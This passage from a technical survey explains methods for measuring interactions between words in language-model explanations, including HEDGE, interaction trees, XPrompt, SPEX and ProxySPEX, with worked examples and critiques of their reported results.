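1. Replace the words around the phrase with alternatives drawn from a language model.
2. In each new sentence, measure how much the output changes when padding tokens replace the phrase.
3. Average the changes.

To score "good" in "not good", the method might replace "not" with "very" and "quite", which gives "good" a positive score. Masking "good" in the original text gives it a negative score. Jin and colleagues used 20 samples and replaced up to ten neighbouring words, which takes 40 model runs per phrase.

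The samples don't always remove the influence of the original context. The language model generates words that fit the phrase, so it will usually fill the gap beside "Hong" with "Kong" again. The score for "Hong" is then close to an ordinary leave-one-out score and doesn't show any redundancy between the two words.

Jin and colleagues compared phrase scores for a BERT sentiment classifier with human ratings of the phrases' sentiment. Scores from sampling and occlusion had a correlation of 0.66 with the ratings, compared with 0.41 for masking the phrase in its original context and 0.31 for contextual decomposition. However, a gradient-based method that only adds up word scores reached 0.60, so a method can score fairly high on this test without measuring interactions. For an LSTM, showing the network only the phrase worked about as well (0.559) as sampling and occlusion (0.565).

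### HEDGE on a negated sentence

HEDGE, introduced in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection* (Chen, Zheng and Ji, 2020), works from the top down, starting with the whole sentence and repeatedly cutting it where the parts on either side interact least. It measures the interaction across a cut with the Shapley interaction index, treating each part as a single unit. Using all the other parts of the sentence as context would take too many model runs, so HEDGE considers only the nearest ones, usually two. With two, there are four contexts and at most 16 model outputs per cut.

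In this invented example, a classifier gives "not a bad film" an 87 percent probability of being positive. The probability is 50 percent with every word masked, 40 percent for "not" alone and 17 percent for "a bad film" alone. The interaction across the cut after "not" is therefore 0.87 − 0.40 − 0.17 + 0.50 = 0.80. The table shows the remaining steps. A part's score is the probability of the predicted label minus that of the other label, with all words outside that part masked.

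| Step | Interaction across each possible cut | Chosen cut | Scores of the new parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | not / a bad film: 0.80; not a / bad film: 0.82; not a bad / film: 0.05 | not a bad / film | "not a bad" +0.64, "film" 0 |
| 2 | not / a bad: 0.80; not a / bad: 0.82 | not / a bad | "not" −0.20, "a bad" −0.76 |
| 3 | a / bad: 0.02 | a / bad | "a" 0, "bad" −0.80 |

HEDGE splits off "film" first because it hardly interacts with the other words, and keeps "not" and "bad" together as long as possible. Reading the scores from the bottom up shows that "a bad" is strongly negative and that adding "not" makes the phrase positive.

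Chen and colleagues used HEDGE to compare two models on a real review containing the same phrase, "not a bad". BERT correctly classed the review as positive, and HEDGE isolated the phrase at its first step. An LSTM classed the review as negative, and HEDGE's tree for the LSTM showed no such interaction between "not" and "bad". The two models differed in the same way on a review containing "never fails".

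Chen and colleagues tested whether the words in HEDGE's top-scoring phrases work together by moving the words of each phrase to random places in the sentence. On short film reviews, this lowered BERT's probability for its original prediction by an average of 0.124. For an LSTM the drop was 0.020, compared with 0.015 for phrases chosen by Singh and colleagues' method. Moving words tests sensitivity to word order, which is related to interaction but not the same. Longer phrases also have more words to move, so a method can do better just by choosing longer phrases.

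Chen and colleagues also asked people to guess a model's prediction from its top-scoring phrase of up to five words. For the LSTM, the guesses matched the prediction 89 percent of the time with HEDGE, 85 percent with LIME and 82 percent with leave-one-out. Although BERT was the more accurate model, the figure for HEDGE was only 75 percent, so a phrase can matter to a model without making its prediction obvious to a person.

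### Merging the neighbours that interact most

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Building Interpretable Interaction Trees for Deep NLP Models*, built their trees from the bottom up. They start with single words and repeatedly merge two neighbours a and b. For each phrase, they calculate B, the phrase's Shapley value as a single unit minus the Shapley values of its words, each measured with the phrase's other words absent. For two words, B is the Shapley interaction index. The method merges the pair with the largest value of

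|B_ab| / ( |B_ab| + |B_left| + |B_right| + |φ_a| + |φ_b| ),

where B_left and B_right are the interactions of a and b with their outer neighbours, and φ_a and φ_b are their own Shapley values. A pair therefore merges early if its interaction is large compared with everything else that involves its two members.

The absolute values matter because HEDGE cuts where the signed interaction is lowest. A strong redundancy has a large negative interaction, so HEDGE cuts there first, as if it were the weakest link. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated the problem with 2,048 artificial functions of 11 yes-or-no inputs, whose true groups were known. In half of the functions, AND joined the inputs within each group and OR joined the groups. The other half swapped AND and OR.

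| Method | True groups found, AND within groups | True groups found, OR within groups |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction trees | 96.6% | 98.9% |
| HEDGE | 99.8% | 0% |

Taking absolute values is not enough by itself. When Zhang and colleagues merged the neighbours with the largest absolute Shapley interaction, they found only 61 percent of the groups, because this rule does not distinguish interactions within groups from those between them.

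The trees had a smaller advantage on real text. In the word-shuffling test on a BERT sentiment model, they scored 0.037 and HEDGE scored 0.033. The gap was wider for an LSTM, where the trees scored 0.036 and HEDGE 0.004. HEDGE's BERT score comes from Zhang and colleagues' implementation and is about a quarter of the 0.124 that Chen and colleagues reported for the same dataset, so the test seems to depend heavily on details of the setup.

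The trees also only loosely resembled grammatical ones. For a BERT model that judged whether sentences were grammatical, the overlap with a parser's trees was 36 on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with 15 for random trees. For the BERT sentiment model, it was 18, compared with 16 for random ones. Dividing a text into grammatical phrases may therefore not find the groups of words that a model combines.

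### What adjacency saves and what it hides

Both kinds of tree consider only groups of consecutive words. A text of 100 words has 5,050 such groups, counting single words and the whole text, which is few enough to search. The restriction also keeps the result readable, since a tree that splits in two at every branch shows at most 199 of those groups.

The drawback is that two distant words can share a group only if it also contains every word between them. Every possible first cut separates the first and last words of a sentence. If those two words interact, their interaction adds the same amount to the score for each cut, so it doesn't affect where HEDGE divides the sentence, and the words never share a group again. In a tree built by merging neighbours, the two words join the same group only in the final merger, where their interaction is mixed with all the others between the two merged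 groups.

Zhang and colleagues checked how often, at each merger in film reviews, a pair of non-adjacent parts had a stronger relative interaction than the chosen neighbours. Over the first five mergers, such a pair existed in at most 3 percent of cases for BERT, but in up to 19 percent for an LSTM. Jin and colleagues similarly found that widening the replaced context stopped improving their scores after a certain point. Both findings come from short texts about a single subject, but in a prompt of several pages, an instruction at the top may apply to a passage near the end, and two copies of the same instruction may be far apart.

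*CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 2023 method by Ju and colleagues drops the earlier requirement that words in a group be adjacent, but that neither this method nor HEDGE handles long inputs well.

### Choosing the groups by hand

Contextual decomposition needs access to a network's internal calculations, which companies often don't provide for their models. Researchers still treat phrases as units in newer models, using masking, which requires only the outputs. Boyle and colleagues' tool, CafGa, lets users divide a prompt into words, sentences or any groups they like. It then masks whole groups and estimates a Shapley value for each group with Kernel SHAP. The tool requests ten responses to each masked prompt and counts how many meet a condition the user sets, such as containing the word "no".

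Boyle and colleagues describe a developer who asked GPT-4o-mini whether to recommend a restaurant to a customer. Its only dish was steak tartare, and the customer didn't want raw meat, so the model correctly said no. Scoring whole sentences identified the two relevant ones. The developer then separated out phrases such as "signature and only dish", which raised the fidelity score in the tool, CafGa, from 0.77 to 0.96. This score measures how quickly the output changes as the tool deletes or restores the highest-scoring groups. Smaller groups make it easier to delete only the decisive words, so using them should raise the score somewhat.

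The scores don't establish the developer's conclusion that the model followed the correct reasoning. A model that said no after seeing either fact, without combining them, would produce the same Shapley values as one that combined them, just as the AND and OR spam filters produced the same values. To tell these models apart, the developer would need the interaction between the two spans of text, which is a second difference, as it is for two words. Measuring it takes only four versions of the prompt if the rest of the prompt stays visible, and the spans can be any length and needn't be adjacent. The standard error of the estimate could be as high as 32 percentage points with ten responses per version, but would be at most 10 points with 100 responses per version.

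In a small study, ten people made explanations with CafGa, and four experts compared these with the output of two automatic methods. The experts preferred the handmade explanations 64 percent of the time, those from MExGen, a method for long texts, 28 percent of the time, and those from PartitionSHAP 8 percent of the time. These preferences show which explanations the experts found helpful, but not which were most faithful to the model. Participants without machine learning experience rated CafGa's ease of use 3.0 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.0 among the others.

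*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes MExGen, a method that chooses its groups automatically. According to Boyle and colleagues, it scores large units such as paragraphs first, then divides only the highest-scoring one. PIZZA, a software library from the interpretability company Leap, scores overlapping chunks of a prompt and divides every chunk whose score exceeds a threshold. It works with closed models such as ChatGPT. If an answer depends on about a tenth of the prompt, Leap expects the search to need far fewer runs than masking each token separately, though a badly chosen threshold could make it need four times as many.

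Starting with large chunks helps detect redundancy when the repeated information falls within one chunk. If a chunk contains both "doctor" and "patient", masking it removes both and the output changes a lot. When the search splits the chunk between the nouns, each half scores low, and this sharp drop is a sign of redundancy. But if the two nouns start in different chunks, both chunks may score below the threshold, and the search will never split them.

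### Searching for the most influential set

Instead of starting with phrases, Chang and colleagues search for any k tokens, adjacent or not, whose joint removal most reduces the probability of the original answer. Their method is XPrompt, which they renamed in the version published at a 2025 conference, *JoPA* (Chang, Cao and colleagues, 2025). For a prompt x and an answer y, it looks for the set S of exactly k tokens that maximises

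p(y | x) − p(y | x without S).

There are usually too many sets to try them all, so XPrompt searches as follows:

1. With every token visible, calculate the gradient of the answer's probability with respect to each token's on–off switch.
2. Mask the k tokens with the largest gradients, ignoring their signs.
3. Choose one masked and one visible token at random, favouring those with large gradients, and swap them.
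4. Run the model on the new prompt. Keep the swap if the original answer has become less probable, and undo it otherwise.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 a fixed number of times.

The method calculates the gradient only once, and each further attempt takes one ordinary model run. Oddly, step 3 also favours large gradients when choosing which masked tokens to restore, so the tokens that seemed most important at the start are the most likely to return to the prompt. The gradient still helps, as the average log-probability of the original answer fell to −69.4 after 50 rounds, compared with −66.4 when the search began from a random set and −67.5 when it chose its swaps at random. The average was still falling, so more rounds might have found better sets.

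Chang and colleagues tested XPrompt on LLaMA-2 7B and Vicuna 7B, two chat models from 2023, with 100 to 120 prompts from each of three datasets: general instructions, technology news that needed a headline, and questions from people seeking mental health advice. To score each method, they masked the three tokens it ranked highest and divided the resulting probability of the original answer by its probability given the full prompt, so a lower ratio is better.

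| Model and prompts | Random tokens | Integrated gradients | Captum | XPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2, instructions | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| LLaMA-2, news | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| LLaMA-2, mental health | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Vicuna, instructions | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Vicuna, news | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Vicuna, mental health | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.78 |

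XPrompt had the lowest ratio in every row, but it searches for a low ratio, so the comparison favours it. A more independent test is how much the newly generated answers differ from the originals. For LLaMA-2, their similarity in meaning was 0.04 to 0.06 lower with XPrompt than with Captum, on a scale where identical texts score 1. For Vicuna, the difference was 0.01 or less.

The results offer some indirect evidence of interactions. Captum gives each token a leave-one-out score. If the tokens' effects on the probability simply added up, no search could find a better set than the three tokens with the highest scores. XPrompt found better sets, which suggests that the effects don't add up, provided that Captum's scores and the final test mask tokens in the same way. The largest gap, on news prompts with LLaMA-2, is less clear evidence because Captum did little better than random there and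 worse than integrated gradients, so its scores may have been poor for some other reason.

Chang and colleagues also report that XPrompt took about 15 seconds per prompt and Captum between 1,170 and 1,807 seconds. They attribute the difference to Captum generating new output for each token. But a basic leave-one-out calculation needs one run per token, so a 50-token prompt should take about as long as 50 rounds of XPrompt's search. The difference in reported times is probably due more to the software than to scoring tokens one at a time.

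One of their examples shows a joint effect directly. In a prompt about publishing a book, masking either "publish" or "publishing" alone left the answer much the same, but masking both changed it substantially. Each word could stand in for the other, as with the doctor and his patient.

### What the chosen set leaves out

XPrompt returns a set of tokens, but its objective gives neither the sign nor the size of the interaction between them. As with the suffix about a long story, the joint effect can be the same whether the tokens' separate effects add up, the tokens are redundant, or they have an effect only when all are present.

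The user must also choose k in advance. If only two tokens matter, a search with k = 3 adds a third that has little to do with the answer. If a prompt repeats a one-token instruction five times and one copy is enough, masking any three copies leaves two in place, and the search finds nothing. Trying several values of k helps. For LLaMA-2, the probability ratio fell steeply up to k = 2 and more slowly from there to k = 5, which suggests that two tokens often accounted for much of the effect.

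The search can miss completely redundant tokens even when k is large enough. If either of two tokens is sufficient, masking one changes nothing, and both may have gradients close to zero, in which case neither is likely to be in the starting set. A swap that masks just one of them brings no improvement, so XPrompt undoes it and may never test the two together. The search is more likely to find both tokens when each has a small effect alone, as in the doctor and patient example, because it can then find them one after the other.

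After the search finds a set of three tokens, eight model runs are enough to measure every interaction among them. Chang and colleagues had already created the four prompts needed to measure the interaction between "publish" and "publishing". Recording the probability of the original answer for each prompt would have shown how redundant the two words were.

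## Finding interactions in long prompts

Eight model runs are enough to measure every interaction among three words, but choosing which words to test is hard in a long prompt, since 100 words form about 79 million sets of up to five. The methods below mask many words at once, record the outputs, and then work out which few sets of words could have produced them, without testing every set individually.

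### The Fourier form

Möbius coefficients describe v(S) with terms that switch on when all the words in a set are visible. The Fourier form uses terms that change sign instead. Each set of words T has a coefficient F(T), which counts as it stands when an even number of the words in T are visible and with its sign reversed when the number is odd:

v(S) = Σ F(T) × (−1)^|S ∩ T|.

The sum runs over all 2ⁿ sets T, and |S ∩ T| is the number of visible words in T. A coefficient is an average of the outputs over all 2ⁿ masked texts, with the same signs:

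F(T) = (1/2ⁿ) × Σ v(S) × (−1)^|S ∩ T|.

The OR spam filter has a coefficient of ¾ for the empty set and −¼ each for "free", "prize" and the pair. The table shows how they add up for each masked text.

| Visible words | Empty set | "free" | "prize" | Pair | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | ¾ | −¼ | −¼ | −¼ | 0 |
| "free" | ¾ | +¼ | −¼ | +¼ | 1 |
| "prize" | ¾ | −¼ | +¼ | +¼ | 1 |
| both | ¾ | +¼ | +¼ | −¼ | 1 |

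The first coefficient is the average output. A word that raises the output has a negative coefficient, and multiplying it by −2 gives the word's Banzhaf value, here ½. Multiplying the pair's coefficient by 4 gives the Banzhaf interaction index, here −1. Apart from their signs, these coefficients are also the weights in Hahn and Rofin's formula for sensitivity.

The AND filter's coefficients are ¼, −¼, −¼ and +¼, so the two filters have the same single-word coefficients and opposite pair coefficients. A word's Shapley value is −2 × Σ F(T)/|T|, summed over the sets that contain the word and have an odd number of members. This sum excludes pairs, so the two filters have the same Shapley values.

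The squared coefficients, excluding the empty set's, add up to the variance of the output over random masks. For the OR filter, the variance is 3/16 and the pair contributes 1/16, so the best possible sum of word effects has an R² of ⅔.

The Fourier form is also less sensitive to noise. A Fourier coefficient averages the outputs, which reduces the noise. A Möbius coefficient for ten words instead adds and subtracts 1,024 outputs, so its noise has about 1,024 times the variance of the noise in a single output. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, report that an earlier algorithm for finding large Möbius coefficients fails in practice because of this amplification.

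Rewriting 2ⁿ outputs as 2ⁿ coefficients helps only if most of the coefficients are negligible. The methods for long prompts assume that only a few coefficients are large (sparsity) and that most of the large ones involve few words (low degree). *Trade-off Between Efficiency and Consistency for Removal-based Explanations* (2022) used Harmonica, an algorithm for recovering functions with these properties, to explain a model's outputs on masked inputs. SPEX later applied the idea to inputs of about 1,000 words.

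### Mixing coefficients and separating them again

SPEX chooses its masks so that each calculation mixes many coefficients together in a known way. A small example shows how. Take four words from one of Kang and colleagues' sentences, "Her acting never fails to impress", and leave the other two visible. Give each word a random two-digit binary label, say 01 for "acting", 10 for "never", 11 for "fails" and 01 for "impress". The labels determine four masks, and one combination of the four outputs is

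¼ × [ v(none) − v(acting, fails, impress) + v(never, fails) − v(acting, never, impress) ].

This total equals F(acting) + F(impress) + F(never, fails) + F(all four). Three similar combinations of the same outputs contain the other twelve coefficients. If only one coefficient in a total is large, the total is close to that coefficient's value, and the remaining problem is to identify which one it is.

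For that, SPEX runs the masks again with some words flipped, so that they are visible where they were masked and masked where they were visible. Flipping a word reverses the sign of every coefficient whose set contains it. Flipping "never" and then, separately, "acting" is enough here:

| The large coefficient | After flipping "never" | After flipping "acting" |
|---|---|---|
| "acting" | same sign | reversed |
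| "impress" | same sign | same sign |
| "never", "fails" | reversed | same sign |
| all four words | reversed | reversed |

The example takes 12 runs instead of 16, and the reduction is far greater for a long prompt. Flipping 100 words one at a time would still take more runs than necessary, so SPEX flips about 40 groups of words, chosen using a BCH code, which is a kind of error-correcting code. Such a code adds check digits to a message so that the receiver can repair digits corrupted by noise. In SPEX, the pattern of sign changes serves as the check digits, and decoding it gives the set of words.

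The noise comes partly from the smaller coefficients in the same total, and it can make a sign come out wrong. With Kang and colleagues' settings, basic decoding is guaranteed to work if the number of words in the set plus the number of wrong signs is at most five. The guarantee therefore allows three wrong signs for a pair but none for a set of five words. SPEX uses a refined decoder that accounts for how uncertain each sign is and sometimes succeeds beyond this limit.

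Two large coefficients may also fall into the same total. SPEX therefore repeats the whole procedure with three independent sets of labels, which usually separate the two at least once. When SPEX identifies a coefficient, it subtracts that coefficient from every total that contains it. This may leave another large coefficient alone in a total, and the decoding continues until it finds no new coefficients.

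With eight-digit labels and a prompt of 93 to 215 words, this takes 3 × 256 × 41 = 31,488 model runs. Six-digit labels reduce the number to 7,872, but each group then has only 64 totals to keep the large coefficients apart. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, estimate roughly 20,000 runs for 100 words and interactions up to order five. The number of runs grows slowly with prompt length, and 1,000 words take 43,008 runs with eight-digit labels. For shorter inputs, Kang and colleagues suggest the simpler approach of listing all Fourier coefficients up to a low order and fitting them with the Lasso.

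### How well SPEX predicts masked outputs

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews with DistilBERT and on two question-answering datasets, DROP and HotpotQA, with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. DROP questions involve counting, adding and sorting, while HotpotQA questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The units were words in the reviews and DROP, and sentences in HotpotQA. The table shows the average R² on 10,000 new random masks per text. The comparison column gives the better result of LIME and Banzhaf values, which both predict by adding up the scores of single units.

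| Task and length | SPEX | Best plain sum | Coefficients SPEX used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.84 | 370 |
| Reviews, 64–127 words | 0.87 | 0.66 | 118 |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | 82 |
| DROP, 64–127 words | 0.51 | 0.30 | 56 |
| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | 0.48 | 36 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.87 | 0.38 | 108 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | 73 |

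Kang and colleagues describe the improvement for long inputs as up to 20 percent, which corresponds to differences of about 0.2 in R². This is good evidence that interactions matter for these models, but weaker evidence that SPEX is better than other interaction methods, because Faith-Banzhaf did about as well wherever it was feasible to run. On HotpotQA inputs of 32 to 63 sentences, Faith-Banzhaf reached an R² of 0.59 using only pairs, and SPEX reached 0.57. SPEX has the advantage on inputs so long that listing every pair or triple takes too much time.

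HotpotQA also has human labels for the sentences needed to answer each question. SPEX recovered more of them than third-order Faith-Shap or Faith-Banzhaf did at every number of masks. In one text of 128 sentences, the largest three-way interaction SPEX found was among the three labelled sentences.

### The trolley that was heading away

SPEX needs only a model's outputs, so Kang and colleagues could also apply it to GPT-4o mini, a closed model. They gave the model a 47-word variation on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is heading away from five people tied to a track, and pulling a lever to redirect it might cause physical strain. The model had to judge the statement "You should not pull the lever." The statement is true because nobody is in danger, but the model answered "False" 92.1 percent of the time. Kang and colleagues used the log-probability of "True" minus that of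 "False" as the value function.

Shapley values attributed the error mostly to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative fourth-order interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley". These words are typical of the original dilemma, so the model may have treated the prompt as that dilemma and given the usual answer.

Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026) describe a follow-up on the same puzzle in *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs*. Replacing "trolley" with "tram" or "streetcar" had little effect, but replacing all four words with synonyms brought the failure rate close to zero. They call the interaction a synergy, which is consistent with its negative measured value because the four words jointly favour "False" and the value function measures support for "True".

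The follow-up, which uses the complete puzzle, shows that "trolley" is not responsible by itself. It doesn't show that all four words are involved, since replacing only "pulling" and "lever" with synonyms might have worked just as well. Testing sixteen versions of the puzzle, one for each choice of which words to replace, would show whether all four are.

The 3-billion-parameter Llama model made the same mistake almost as often, answering correctly 11.8 percent of the time, but its interactions were different. One of the strongest involved "you haven't yet", from a remark in the final sentence that the reader hasn't stretched. Deleting that whole sentence, which only gives a reason not to pull the lever, raised accuracy to 20.8 percent. So an explanation of one model's error may not apply to another model that gives the same wrong answer.

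### Replacing the code with decision trees

Tens of thousands of runs are affordable for DistilBERT but not for a large model that charges by the token. ProxySPEX, by largely the same researchers, gets by with fewer:

1. Mask the text at random many times and record the model's outputs.
2. Train boosted decision trees to predict the outputs from the masks. In boosting, each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones.
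3. Calculate the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly and keep the largest. About 200 are usually enough.
4. If it improves predictions on data held back from the fit, re-estimate these coefficients by regression on the original outputs.

The third step works up each tree from the bottom. At each split on a word, it pairs each coefficient from the branch where the word is masked with the matching one from the branch where it is visible. Half their sum is the new coefficient for the same set of words, and half their difference is the coefficient for that set with the split word added.

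A tree for the OR filter could split first on "free", output 1 if it is visible, and otherwise split on "prize". The lower split outputs 0 or 1, so its coefficients are ½ for the empty set and −½ for "prize". The visible branch of the upper split is the constant 1, so the empty set gets (½ + 1)/2 = ¾ and "free" gets (½ − 1)/2 = −¼. "Prize" and the pair each get half of −½, or −¼, so all four coefficients match the ones above.

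Butler and colleagues compared ProxySPEX with SPEX and with the Lasso, which fits a plain sum, on four tasks:

| Task | Units | Number of units | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | words | 256–512 | DistilBERT |
| DROP | words | 256–512 | Llama |
| HotpotQA | sentences | 64–128 | Llama |
| MS-COCO (captioned photos) | image patches and words | 60–85 | CLIP |

All of these models are small. The main text of the paper names 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama, and the appendix names a 3-billion-parameter one.

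ProxySPEX had a higher R² than the Lasso on all four tasks, by about 15 to 25 percent on average, depending on the number of masks. The gap widened with more masks because the Lasso soon stopped improving. We would expect this if the Lasso is missing interactions, since a plain sum can't represent them however many masks are used. SPEX matched the Lasso only with the largest numbers of masks.

On the film reviews and the captions, ProxySPEX needed about a tenth as many runs as SPEX for equally accurate predictions. It saved less time, running about three times faster on the reviews and five times faster on the captions, because training the trees also takes time. ProxySPEX can still require thousands of runs. The experiments used between 2 and 8 times n log₂ n masks, which is 1,300 to 5,300 runs for 100 sentences and 6,900 to 27,700 for a review of 400 words. ContextCite, by comparison, fits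 its plain sum to a few dozen runs.

Two methods from 2026 build on the same idea. ProxySHAP, discussed earlier with the interaction indices, skips the Fourier step. Thies and colleagues point out that, in the worst case, the computation for that step quadruples with each extra level of a tree, which forces ProxySPEX to discard some of what the trees have learned. Unlike ProxySPEX, ProxySHAP also corrects for what the trees miss, but this correction takes a lot of computation for long prompts. For interactions of order three among 100 words, Thies and colleagues' rule requires many more than 10,000 runs.

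*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) uses boosted trees to pick out large coefficients of sets with an odd number of words, then estimates them by regression. Only these sets affect Shapley values, so the method can use three-word interactions to improve single-word scores. It can't help find pairs because it leaves them out by design.

Researchers also apply these tools to training examples and attention heads. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), which does not model interactions, did about as well as ProxySPEX in one comparison on attention heads.

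### Are there really only a few interactions?

Whether a function counts as sparse depends on how we write it. The table gives the number of non-zero coefficients for three functions of ten words, each of which outputs 0 or 1.

| The output is 1 if | Fourier coefficients | Möbius coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| all ten words are visible | 1,024 | 1 |
| at least one word is visible | 1,024 | 1,023 |
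| an odd number of words are visible | 2 | 1,023 |

If a ten-word idiom affects the output only when all ten words are present, it has one nonzero Möbius coefficient but 1,024 nonzero Fourier coefficients. Evidence that Möbius coefficients are sparse therefore doesn't by itself justify SPEX, which needs sparse Fourier coefficients.

Much of the evidence for sparsity comes from Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2023) proves that a model has relatively few large Möbius coefficients if it has no interactions above some order M, its average output rises as more words become visible, and that output does not fall too steeply when words are masked. The bound on the number of large coefficients is weak if positive and negative interactions nearly cancel.

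They then tested three language models with up to 7 billion parameters on 1,000 sentences, selecting ten words from each. Of the 1,024 possible interactions, an average of about 29 to 51, depending on the model, were larger than 5 percent of the largest one. The theory allowed roughly 180 to 290. The average output rose steadily in 85 to 90 percent of the sentences. The proof doesn't cover the remaining sentences, but they also had few large interactions.

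These measurements are useful, but the theory supports them less than it seems to. Ren and colleagues set M to 9, so with ten words the first condition excludes just one of the 1,024 sets. The 5 percent threshold also allows many small interactions, which could add up to a large total.

Ren and colleagues list several cases in which the coefficients are not sparse, including noisy outputs, functions of parity, and ORs over many words. The group's newer work handles these ORs by adding a second kind of term. An AND term, like a Möbius coefficient, contributes when all the words in its set are visible, and an OR term contributes when at least one is. A ten-word OR then needs one term instead of 1,023.

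Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, fitted such terms to language models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, using 100 sentences with ten words or phrases chosen by hand in each. Across these and several vision models, the average number of large terms ranged from 10 to 79. The 100 largest terms predicted the outputs on all 1,024 masked versions with an R² of 0.997. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* also reports that the top 3 to 5 percent of interactions predict outputs closely. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) finds few large interactions in eleven models, including versions of Qwen, Llama and Gemma.

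Part of this sparsity comes from the fitting procedure. With both AND and OR terms, there are 2,048 unknowns and only 1,024 outputs, so many explanations fit perfectly. Zhang and colleagues choose the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, which tends to give a short list. In the example of the doctor and his patient, the output was 0 with neither noun, 0.8 with either and 1.0 with both. AND terms alone describe this as 0.8 for each noun and −0.6 for the pair, a total of 2.2 in absolute value. With OR terms, it can be 0.2 for each noun and +0.6 for "either noun", a total of 1.0. The second description is arguably easier to read, but it describes the same model, with the redundancy between the nouns now shown as a positive term instead of a negative one.

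*Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (2024), also from this group, found that its extraction method gave sparser results than plain AND interactions from the same kind of analysis. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the objective encourages sparsity and that AND and OR terms are not the only way to represent what a network does, but they reply that nothing guaranteed such a short list would fit so well. That seems fair for ten chosen phrases, but it doesn't show how the number of terms grows when a prompt has hundreds of words.

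SPEX's results on longer texts are mixed. The number of coefficients it used fell from 370 for the shortest reviews to 82 for the longest, but its predictions also became less accurate, with R² falling from 1.00 to 0.71. Long reviews therefore probably have many small coefficients that SPEX doesn't find, rather than fewer interactions. In the shortest reviews, where it can find nearly all the coefficients, it used 37 percent of those possible, so even there the interactions were not very sparse.

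When the coefficients are not sparse, most totals contain several large ones, and their sign patterns decode to nothing or to the wrong set. Kang and colleagues warn that SPEX can fail in this situation. A user would notice the failure because the surrogate would poorly predict the model's output on new masked texts.

### A partly built-in hierarchy

ProxySPEX also assumes that large coefficients are hierarchical, much as in the heredity rule. For example, if a set of three words has a large coefficient, some of the pairs and single words in it should too.

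To measure it, Butler and colleagues took 20 samples from the film-review and captioning tasks and ran SPEX on them until R² exceeded 0.9. They listed the sets with the largest coefficients and calculated, for each set, the share of its subsets with one fewer member that were also on the list. The average was consistently above 80 percent. A stricter measure, which requires every subset to be on the list, fell as the list grew.

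Single words inflate the 80 percent figure. A single word has only one smaller subset, the empty set, whose coefficient is the average output and usually large, so single words score 100 percent almost automatically. A list with the empty set, 59 single words and 40 pairs would score (60 + 40 × ½)/100 = 80 percent even if only one word of each pair were also on the list by itself. The measurements also come only from DistilBERT and CLIP, neither of which generates text.

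The Fourier form also creates some of the hierarchy. In the toy model of "break a leg", no word or pair has any effect without the rest of the idiom, yet all eight Fourier coefficients are +⅛ or −⅛, so the idiom would score 100 percent for hierarchy. A word's Fourier coefficient reflects its average effect over random masks, and the coefficient for "leg" is nonzero because the other two words are sometimes visible.

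A decision tree chooses its first split by looking for a word that makes a difference on average. In "It is not true that he did not pay", neither "not" does, so a tree has no reason to start with either one, even though a second split would explain the whole effect. Butler and colleagues found that boosted trees did poorly in a simulation with effects from ten random sets of five inputs and no effects from smaller sets. SPEX doesn't depend on hierarchy and could find a pair like the two "not"s, but it needs more runs.

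### Half of the prompt is missing

SPEX and ProxySPEX use masks that hide each word with a probability of one half. For a 100-word prompt, 96 percent of such masks leave between 40 and 60 words visible, and only about one in 25,000 leaves 70 or more. The coefficients and R² values therefore describe how the model responds to text with about half its words hidden, while the user wants to know how it responds to the full prompt.

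A surrogate can fit the output closely on random masks and still be far off on the complete prompt. Suppose one word adds 1 to the output whenever it is visible, and ten other words together add another 1 only when all ten are visible. The output for the complete prompt is then 2. If a random mask hides each word with probability 1/2, all ten words stay visible in about one mask in 1,024. A surrogate that ignores them therefore has an R² of 0.996 on random masks but misses half of the output for the complete prompt.

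In the trolley puzzle too, some of the interaction among "trolley", "pulling" and "lever" may come from masked texts in which the model is making no mistake. Half of the masks hide "away", and without that word a careful reader might also assume that the trolley was heading towards the five people and reasonably answer "False". The synonym test is more convincing than the interaction score because it leaves the rest of the puzzle intact.

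Hiding fewer words only partly solves the problem. If each mask hid 10 percent of the words instead of half, a five-word idiom would stay intact in 59 percent of masks instead of 3 percent. But two redundant words would both be hidden in only 1 percent of masks instead of 25 percent, so the redundancy would be much harder to detect.

One published test stays close to the original text. Butler and colleagues used each surrogate to choose a few words or sentences whose removal should change the output most, then removed them and ran the model. Removing those chosen with ProxySPEX changed the output over 20 percent more than removing those chosen with the Lasso. This suggests that interactions learned from damaged texts apply at least partly to the real prompt. Computing the second difference with everything else visible checks any particular pair on the list directly and takes three more runs.

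## Testing whether measured interactions are real

Measuring the interaction of two words means running the model on three altered prompts, even when the rest of the prompt stays visible. If the model reacts to the alterations themselves, the result may have little to do with how it handles the original text. Researchers have checked their methods by comparing interaction scores with rules that a model must have learned, grammar, the model's outputs on other masked texts, and human readers' judgments.

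### Brackets with known partners

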